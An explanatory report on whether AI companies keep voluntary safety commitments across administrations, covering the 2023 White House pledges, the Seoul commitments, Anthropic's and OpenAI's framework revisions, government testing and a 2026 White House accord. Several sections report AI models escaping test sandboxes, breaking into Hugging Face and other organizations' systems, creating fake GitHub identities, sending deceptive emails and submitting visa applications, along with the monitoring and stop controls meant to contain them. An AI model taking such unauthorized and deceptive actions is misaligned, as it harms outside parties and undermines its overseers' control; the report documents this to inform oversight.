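Companies must decide whether to join without knowing who will run the government later. If an administrator promises fewer inspections in a memorandum, the next administrator can withdraw the promise with another memorandum. Economists call this a commitment problem. A promise is worth less when the person making it can't guarantee that their successors will keep it.

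Suppose a plant must spend 10 on equipment to join a program that rewards it with 3 a year. A plant that joins at the start of a four-year presidential term would earn 12 before the next administration takes office, so it would come out ahead even if the program then ended. With two years left, it would earn only 6 in that time. Joining is then worthwhile only if the chance that the next administration will keep the program for a full term is at least one in three. With one year left, the chance must be at least 58 percent. Recruitment should therefore become harder as an election approaches, especially for programs that require expensive changes.

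Companies' promises to a government have the same problem. A company that promised safety measures to please one administration, or to avoid its rules, may have less reason to keep that promise under the next. The 2025 change of US administration raised the question of whether this applied to AI companies' promises.

### Statute, contract and goodwill

How easily a new government can withdraw a reward depends on its legal basis.

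| Basis | How the government can withdraw the reward | What a company can do about it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Pass a new law, or let a temporary one expire | Rely on the law in court while it remains in force | Protection from lawsuits under the 2015 cyber-sharing law |
| Contract | End it under its terms, or break it and risk a lawsuit | Sue, usually for compensation | Dutch pollution covenants |
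| Goodwill | Issue a memorandum or stop acting on the promise | Complain or leave | Performance Track's low priority for inspections |

Statutes usually give companies the most security because an agency can't repeal one by itself, though a later Congress can. A statute that authorizes a program may also give them little security if Congress stops funding it.

A contract can make it expensive for a government to change its policy, though it doesn't prevent the change. In the 1980s, US regulators promised favorable accounting treatment to financial institutions that took over failing savings banks. Congress restricted that treatment in 1989. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking its contracts with three of these institutions. Contracts are less suitable for promises about inspections, because regulators must be able to investigate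 a plant that becomes dangerous.

A program based on goodwill is the quickest to set up, because officials need neither a vote in Congress nor long negotiations. They can also close it if it isn't working. A statute protecting Performance Track's rewards would have given members more certainty, but it would also have made inspection relief harder to end for plants that hadn't earned it.

An agency can reduce the risk to members without making a program permanent. The EPA could have stopped admitting plants to Performance Track but let members that were meeting their goals keep their benefits until their three-year commitments ended. A future administrator could still have withdrawn those benefits early, so immediate rewards are safer. A plant keeps the time saved by a faster permit decision even if the program closes the next day, but an agency can end a reduction in inspections at any time.

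## What AI companies promised from 2023 and what they kept

Developers of the most capable AI models promised safety measures to the Biden White House in 2023 and at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in 2024. Several also published their own safety policies, which they can rewrite when they choose. The promises have lasted in that the companies haven't renounced them. It is harder to say whether the companies kept them, because many concern work that outsiders never see.

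### The White House commitments of 2023

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The companies promised to start immediately and to continue until regulations covering the same issues took effect. But the commitments set no deadlines for particular steps and no penalties for breaking a promise. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that nobody set up a way to monitor what companies did or to inform the public. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) notes that some of the promises called for third-party oversight of AI systems,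 but this meant testing the models, not checking whether companies kept their promises.

The original text also covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company could argue that a new model that only matched its rivals' best was exempt. The version companies signed in September covered any model more powerful than the company's own most advanced one.

The promises differ in how much an outsider can check.

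| Promise | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Test models for dangers, using staff and outside experts | Whether the company publishes results, but not how hard the testers tried |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | Whether the company belongs to a forum, but not what it tells the others |
| Protect model weights | Very little, unless a theft becomes public |
| Reward outsiders who find flaws | Whether a reward program exists and covers AI |
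| Help people identify AI-made audio and images | Whether the company's products mark them |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and proper uses | Whether the reports exist and cover these subjects |
| Study risks to society | Published research, but not whether safety staff have any authority |
| Apply AI to major social problems and support education about it | Whether projects exist, but not whether the promise led to them |

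Public reporting is the easiest promise to check, because anyone can notice when a company releases a model without a report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) describes the "transparency reports" that companies agreed to publish.

Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model responds. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A company can describe its security in general terms, but too much detail would help a thief. Outsiders could still check the promise to protect weights through an inspector who examined the company's security in confidence, as nuclear operators' evaluators do with reactors. The White House did not arrange such inspections.

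### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. They searched the documents that each of the 16 companies had published by December 31, 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it met the indicator, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, and they agreed on about 76 percent of the 480 scores. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the promises, and the whole team settled the scores in dispute.

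The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple lowest, with four.

| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| The seven signatories of July 2023 | 69.0% |
| The eight signatories of September 2023 | 44.6% |
| Apple, which signed in July 2024 | 13.3% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 74.4% |
| Companies outside the forum | 40.7% |

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association for AI safety whose members were then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six signed in July 2023. Inflection, the only other company in the first group, scored 36.7 percent, well below the average of the companies that signed in September. A company's score therefore seems to depend less on signing early than on being a large developer of frontier models. Such companies have the most to lose from public distrust of AI, much as DuPont did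 from distrust of chemicals. Some later signatories also largely use other companies' models, so promises about protecting model weights are less relevant to them.

The forum's members may also have scored higher because the forum helps them comply, for example by publishing technical guidance. But membership itself earned them few points. It was the main evidence for one indicator, on sharing information about risks, which accounts for 3.3 percentage points of the almost 34-point gap.

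Protecting model weights was the weakest area. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and the highest scorers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, each met two of the three indicators. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. Only the lower figure is possible, because the average couldn't exceed 21 percent even if all five remaining companies had met two indicators.

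The promise to reward outsiders who report flaws came next, at 34 percent. This result is more damaging, because a company that wants people to report flaws has good reason to advertise the reward. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

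The highest score, 92 percent, was for marking AI-made audio and images, but it overstates what the companies did. Half of them didn't make models that produce audio or images, so they passed without doing anything. The other eight averaged 84 percent, which was still the best result for any promise.

These scores measure what companies disclosed. A company that guards its model weights well but says nothing about it gets no credit, even though the companies had promised only to publish reports on their models, not evidence that they kept their other commitments. The method can also be too generous, because it relies on companies' own documents and gives credit for a constructive step even when the company's other conduct contradicts it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it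 from detecting some abuse.

The results are most reliable for the promise to report publicly, because disclosure is what the companies promised. Even there, Wang and colleagues didn't find enough evidence that OpenAI, the top scorer, had reported its flagship model's limitations or the uses it was suited to. Every company did report what its model could do, which also helps to market the model.

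Like many evaluations of pollution programs, the study can't show what the companies would have done without the promises. OpenAI's two reports on its own progress can't show this either. The first was in an October 2023 document summarized in AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, and the second came before a 2025 summit in Paris.

### What happened to the promises after January 2025

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that made part of the arrangement compulsory. It required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests and how they protected the models' weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Wang and colleagues note that the revocation didn't undo the companies' commitments, which had never depended on it.

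The government had promised AI companies much less for signing than the EPA promised Performance Track's members, so the new administration had little to take away. The main change was that the threat of federal regulation receded, which gave companies less reason to keep their commitments. But they also had little reason to withdraw publicly, because nobody was checking whether they complied.

Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence three weeks before the revocation, so their scores can't show whether companies did less afterwards. Later reviews are less favorable, but they don't measure the same promises. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) describes an index in which seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI. Anthropic ranked first, but the index found companies reversing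 their positions on military use and on limits they had once called red lines. In the same week, Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that a third-party review had found leading companies quietly backing away from some safety protocols. Companies can weaken such policies and still meet the vague promises of 2023.

Laws have begun to cover some of the same practices as the voluntary commitments. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements. California's law is still new, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that the state's choices in implementing it will affect AI policy elsewhere.

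The White House promises were to last only until regulation covered the same issues, so a company could argue that some of them have now expired. The argument is strongest for public reporting. Other promises, such as the one to educate citizens, have no comparable replacement. In September 2026 the White House obtained new voluntary commitments from six companies, all of which except xAI had also signed the 2023 ones.

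### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, along with Mistral AI of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu.ai of China. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

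Each company agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its frontier models. Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* reports that companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't mitigate. This goes further than the White House list, which never requires a company to stop. But each company sets its own threshold for an unacceptable risk, so it can avoid stopping by raising the threshold.

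The Seoul text also gave companies until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish their frameworks. Three leading developers had already published theirs before the Seoul summit. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024, just before the summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, and the deadline probably influenced them. xAI issued only a draft that month, said it would finish within three months, and took until August. Because xAI had named a date, observers could see that it was late, whereas none of the White House promises can be checked so simply.

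METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, finds in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the features these policies share include conditions for halting development, schedules for testing, internal and external oversight, and procedures for changing the policy.

It is easier to check whether a company has published a framework than whether it follows it. Even before the Seoul summit had ended, there were doubts about whether companies would follow through. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a report that three of four developers had not yet given British government testers the early access they had agreed to in 2023.

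The best-known dispute concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google made available to the public in late March 2025 without a safety report. Google published a short report about three weeks later, but critics complained that it left out important details. That August, 60 British legislators signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about its safety testing. Google said it was keeping its commitments. It had described the March release as experimental, and it said the model had gone through safety checks, including by outside testers.

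Both sides had a reasonable argument because the Seoul text doesn't specify how soon a company must report on a model or whether an experimental release counts. The critics' reading fits the purpose of the promise better, since a report lets people judge a model's risks before they rely on it, and those risks don't depend on what the company calls the release. Still, the lapse was in reporting and doesn't show that Google had skipped the tests.

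### Anthropic's pause pledge

Companies can also change their frameworks. Anthropic's original policy required stricter safeguards for models that reached certain levels of capability, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons. Anthropic grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels and said it would pause training of more powerful models if it couldn't put the required ones in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped that pledge.

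The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Some demanding safeguards moved from the first category to the second. One is RAND Security Level 4, a standard for protecting model weights, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI. GovAI also stresses that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguards it already had in place.

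In exchange, Anthropic added two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out goals that the company will grade itself on but doesn't consider "hard commitments". Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models and any gap between its safeguards and its recommendations for the industry. In some circumstances, outside experts must review these reports, with access to nearly all of the text. Anthropic's models didn't yet require such a review when the policy took effect.

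Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change:

- **Its tests gave unclear answers.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low. But passing didn't prove that the risk was high, and by the time longer laboratory studies finished, newer models were available.
- **Governments had moved slowly.** Anthropic had hoped that reaching a dangerous threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act too.
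- **One company couldn't meet the highest requirements alone.** It cites research finding that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Competition mattered too. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Anthropic argues that falling behind would be bad for safety because less careful companies would then lead the field.

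The blogger Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken a promise, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. He also asks why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the revision, argues that some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work and that other companies would reduce risk by making similar changes. It also concedes that people could easily have understood the old policy as a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The author had pushed for the change for about a year, so it wasn't a sudden response to a single model.

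Anthropic has evidence that the old policy changed its conduct while it lasted. The company says the policy pushed it to develop better filters against chemical and biological misuse, and it switched on the corresponding safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies after Anthropic did. But Anthropic says its safeguards came at a reasonable cost, and it gave up the pledge before it had to meet the much more expensive requirements it expected later.

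Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, less than five months after version 3.0. Frequent changes can keep a policy up to date, but they also make it harder for outsiders to know which promises still apply.

### OpenAI's new controls

OpenAI has tightened its policy in some ways and loosened it in others. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* says the company won't deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the more serious "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

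The same framework lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model first. *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), an article on The AI Downside, an anonymous site critical of the industry, highlights this clause. It objects more broadly that each company writes its own thresholds, runs its own tests, judges its own compliance and can revise the rules at will.

OpenAI tightened its controls after an accident in July 2026. During an internal test of hacking ability, its models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports on it.

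OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, gave a second reason for changing course: early evidence suggested that Astra, a model then in development, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI had stopped some training of its upcoming models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also said it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring increased the computing power required by about 20 percent.

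A second escape tested these changes on September 20, when an AI agent in training exploited a flaw in the training environment to send questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI's monitoring noticed within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until October 1.

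On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the resulting rules. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI says it can't yet rely on models' good behavior to prevent harm, so it trains frontier models without internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. Staff can also order a stop, which takes effect within 35 seconds. That limit doesn't include the time staff take to decide, which seems to have caused most of the delay in September. The automatic stop is therefore probably the more important change.

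These measures require sacrifices, which makes them more credible than a promise to take safety seriously. The pauses also weaken the claim that no company can slow down unless its competitors do. But they were short and followed an embarrassing failure, so they don't show that OpenAI would stop for months while a rival caught up.

Critics' complaint that companies judge themselves still applies. OpenAI plans outside testing of its most capable models before public release, but its own staff conduct the reviews between stages, and an internal group settles disagreements about which incidents to publish. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It treats full safety cases, the evidence-based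 arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal to work towards. Regulators can reject a nuclear plant's safety case if it is inadequate, but no outside body has that power in OpenAI's process.

### When is a revision a broken promise?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each called their framework a "living document", so changing the framework isn't by itself a breach. A policy that never changed would soon be useless, since nobody in 2023 could have specified the right safeguards for the models of 2026. But if a company may change any part of its policy at any time, its promise is little more than a statement of current plans.

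Four questions help to distinguish an update from a broken promise:

1. **Does the new text allow something that the old one forbade?** If not, the revision is an update.
2. **Had the old promise already begun to apply?** A company that reaches a danger threshold and then deletes the required pause has broken its promise, whatever the new document says. If it changes the policy earlier, it has withdrawn the promise.
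3. **Does the reason concern the danger or the cost?** Evidence that a safeguard doesn't work is a good reason to drop it. Competition is a weaker reason if the company could foresee it, because a promise to pause only matters when pausing is expensive.
4. **Did the company admit what it was giving up, and give notice?** Notice lets customers, employees and governments that relied on the promise respond before it disappears.

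| Revision | Allows what the old text forbade? | Had the old promise begun to apply? | Main reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge (2026) | Yes | Not clearly | Competition, slow governments, unclear tests | Withdrawn promise |
| OpenAI may relax safeguards if a rival does (2025) | Yes | No sign that it had | Competition | Weakened promise |
| OpenAI adds controls on training (2026) | Apparently not | Possibly, for Astra | Danger | Update |

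Anthropic's revision is the hardest to judge. The company says it acted before reaching the higher levels, but also that its models had clearly approached some thresholds and it couldn't tell whether they had passed them. It applied the stricter safeguards in those cases, which counts in its favor. The unclear test results it gave as a reason for the revision were new information about the danger, but they are a reason for better tests or more caution rather than for dropping the pause. It also cited competition, which was foreseeable in 2023, and governments' failure to act, which may not have been. Anthropic explained the change openly, but it published the new policy on the day it took effect, so nobody outside had time to object.

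The strongest defense of Anthropic is that keeping the pledge might have made the world less safe, if a pause had only let a more reckless company take the lead. That may be true, but it was an equally good reason not to make the pledge. Other companies and governments, which Anthropic had hoped to influence, may have relied on the pledge before Anthropic withdrew it.

On the evidence so far, OpenAI's 2026 changes are an update, but the company began rewriting its framework just as the model Astra approached "Critical", the highest danger level. If the new framework raised the threshold for "Critical" or required less at that level, it would be a weakened promise by the same test, and a broken one if Astra had already crossed the old threshold.

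## US government testing and the White House accord of 2026

No federal law requires AI companies to let the US government test their models before release, but some have agreed to do so since 2024. In 2026 the Trump administration added two more voluntary arrangements. One is a secret framework for testing how well models can hack, and the other is an accord in which six companies promised internal controls and outside audits.

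### The testing agreements

On August 29, 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Biden administration had set up the institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding that gives the institute access to its major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies also agreed to research ways of measuring and reducing the models' risks.

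The memoranda aren't legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Either side can therefore stop cooperating without facing a claim for breach of contract. A company could withhold its next model, or the institute could decline to test it. The institute can suggest improvements but can't insist on them, so the company still decides whether to release a model.

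On May 5, 2026, the institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. A Commerce Department spokesperson told Axios that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). CAISI had renegotiated them to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and President Trump's AI Action Plan, but didn't explain in its announcement what had changed.

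### What the testers receive and who sees the results

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. These versions help testers learn what a model could do for someone who got around its safeguards. If testers asked the public version for help attacking a power grid, for example, it might refuse even if it were capable of helping.

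The agreements also allow tests in classified environments. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts.

The company and officials in several agencies can therefore learn what the tests found, but the public learns only what the center publishes, such as its evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI. In 2026 the center stopped releasing reports on how safely particular systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Without those reports, outsiders can't easily tell whether a government test has ever led a company to change or delay a model.

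### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Trump administration removed "safety" from the institute's name when it created CAISI. Axios had reported that the administration was expected to refocus the institute on speeding up AI development, but CAISI kept testing models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made it the industry's main government contact for testing.

On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". By October 12, CAISI had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

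The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, reportedly lost the job after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also served as the center's acting director. The center's budget is $10 million a year. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

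The White House has become more involved in running the center. Around April, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, said that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

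On November 8 the Associated Press reported that officials at the center had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials who asked not to be named, and the White House didn't answer its specific questions about the center. Critics of the change fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

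### Testing in the United Kingdom

The UK AI Security Institute had tested a US company's model before the 2024 agreements. Anthropic gave it Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing the model in June 2024. The institute shared its results under a partnership that the UK and US governments had signed in April, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

British testers can also examine models without some of their safeguards. In July 2026 the institute tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It turned off important cyber safeguards and deliberately gave the models internet access. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the models then took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site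 where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software there.

The institute disclosed these results even though its own test had caused the problem, and it is now building better network controls and live monitoring. It seems to have broadly the same access to models as CAISSI, but it has about eight times the budget and has continued to publish findings.

### The order behind the testing framework

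The testing agreements cover national security risks in general, while the August 2026 framework focuses on one of them, hacking. It began with an executive order that Trump signed on June 2, after companies developed models that could find and exploit serious software flaws without human help. Mondaq, which publishes commentary by law firms, names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as the models that changed the administration's thinking.

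The administration had considered going further. In early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that the White House was weighing a formal government role in vetting all new models. Some officials wanted the government to see models first without having the power to block them, which is closer to the order Trump signed. An earlier draft asked companies to submit models 90 days ahead, and the final order reduced this to 30, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

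Under the order, a developer can take part in three steps:

1. It asks the government whether its model is a "covered frontier model". Agencies measure the model's hacking ability using classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it qualifies.
2. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", outside organizations that will receive the model early.

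According to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the 30 days come before the model goes to the trusted partners, so the government's access could begin more than a month before public release. The order also bars using these provisions to create a mandatory license or approval process.

Developers may learn little from taking part. The government will share its assessments with them only "as appropriate", and the order sets no deadline for a reply. The 2024 agreements, by contrast, came with a plan to give the companies feedback. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, points out that developers will also find it hard to challenge a decision when they can't see the evidence or standard behind it.

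### What is known about the framework

On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials went through the finished text with those three companies, Meta, Nvidia and others. Nolan reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

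Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. The table combines Nolan's account with Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, while anyone can download the weights of an open model.

| Subject | What sources described | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks | What counts as state of the art or as a national security risk |
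| Open models | Outside the framework, which doesn't restrict them after release | Whether a developer could submit one anyway |
| Timing | A review of up to 30 days, on a version close to release | When companies will start submitting models |
| Security | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access | How far a developer must limit its own staff |
| Reviewers | Officials from several parts of the administration | How they will divide the work |
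| Trusted partners | Early access to covered models | Who they are and whether foreign governments qualify |

Nolan interprets the limits on employees as applying to the developer's own staff, who might otherwise use a model for weeks while the government is still examining it. The limits could matter a great deal because companies often use unreleased models internally, and one of OpenAI's was involved in the break-in at Hugging Face in July.

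Trump had ordered the framework the month before that break-in, but the break-in made the subject more urgent. The White House finished its work only weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

The framework excludes open models, so it doesn't cover the Chinese systems that worry US officials, such as those from Alibaba and Moonshot AI. The government would have had little leverage over these companies anyway. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which China doesn't care about.

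Some US developers of open models have a different worry, that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime", despite the order's promise not to create one.

### The missing text

The White House decided not to publish the framework. The June order classifies the tests and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. An official told Axios that the government doesn't have to "broadcast" everything that is unclassified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House also wouldn't disclose who had seen the text or when companies would begin to use it. Only participating companies would get the details, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026).

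Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger AI rules, objected to the secrecy. It argued that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it.

On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still unpublished. Protect Democracy, another non-profit, had sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act, and the government soon handed over 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions, Kratsios and US chief technology officer Ethan Klein.

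Protect Democracy and the government reached an agreement later that month, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Cairncross's office sent the refusal in a letter. By early December 2026 the White House still hadn't published the framework.

### The accord of September 29

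Unlike the framework, the accord is public, and it concerns what companies do themselves rather than what the government tests. Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, and Trump posted the two-page document on Truth Social, his social media site. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

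The accord followed a series of accidents. By then Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test and got into other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

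1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and after release. This covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should make sure that models don't hack into systems or use them in unintended ways.
2. **An internal checking team.** The team finds out whether the controls are working and whether staff fix the problems that the controls reveal.
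3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent body makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of auditors. They make sure that the company fixes any problems.

Public companies use a similar structure for their accounts. Finance staff apply controls, internal auditors check them, an outside firm examines the results, and a board committee supervises. But financial auditors work to detailed standards that the companies don't write. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop AI safety standards, so their auditors had no common standard to apply at the time of signing.

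The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign, although both signed the White House commitments of 2023 and Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISSI. In all, 10 of the 15 companies that signed in 2023 didn't sign the accord. Some of them, such as Adobe and Salesforce, don't compete to build the most capable models, so the accord would affect them less.

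Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements, and the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, partly because it is "very hard" for an outsider to get into such complex models. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the companies committed to them regardless. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the accord as "a start".

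### The task force and its call for incident reports

A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. His vice chairs are Scott Kupor, Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defense. The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It then had 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology.

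Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the accord. The task force has also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The October meeting didn't cover new laws or rules.

Michael is responsible for a system that will give the government early warning by having companies report breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test. In the same week, the task force's leaders warned all AI companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would "not be tolerated", though they had no new rule to back this up.

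Companies also have to consider who else might use what they report. OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, which the plaintiffs say violated a California law against computer crime. Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its stock market listing. A detailed incident report could help someone bring such a claim if the report became public or a court ordered its release.

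### The deadlines set on December 3

The accord itself set no deadlines. In early November the Associated Press noted that the administration hadn't explained how it would monitor the companies' progress. On December 3 members of the task force met the six companies and agreed on the deadlines in the table. These deadlines come from the White House's statement, as reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

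| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What the commitment leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop a training run or a release |
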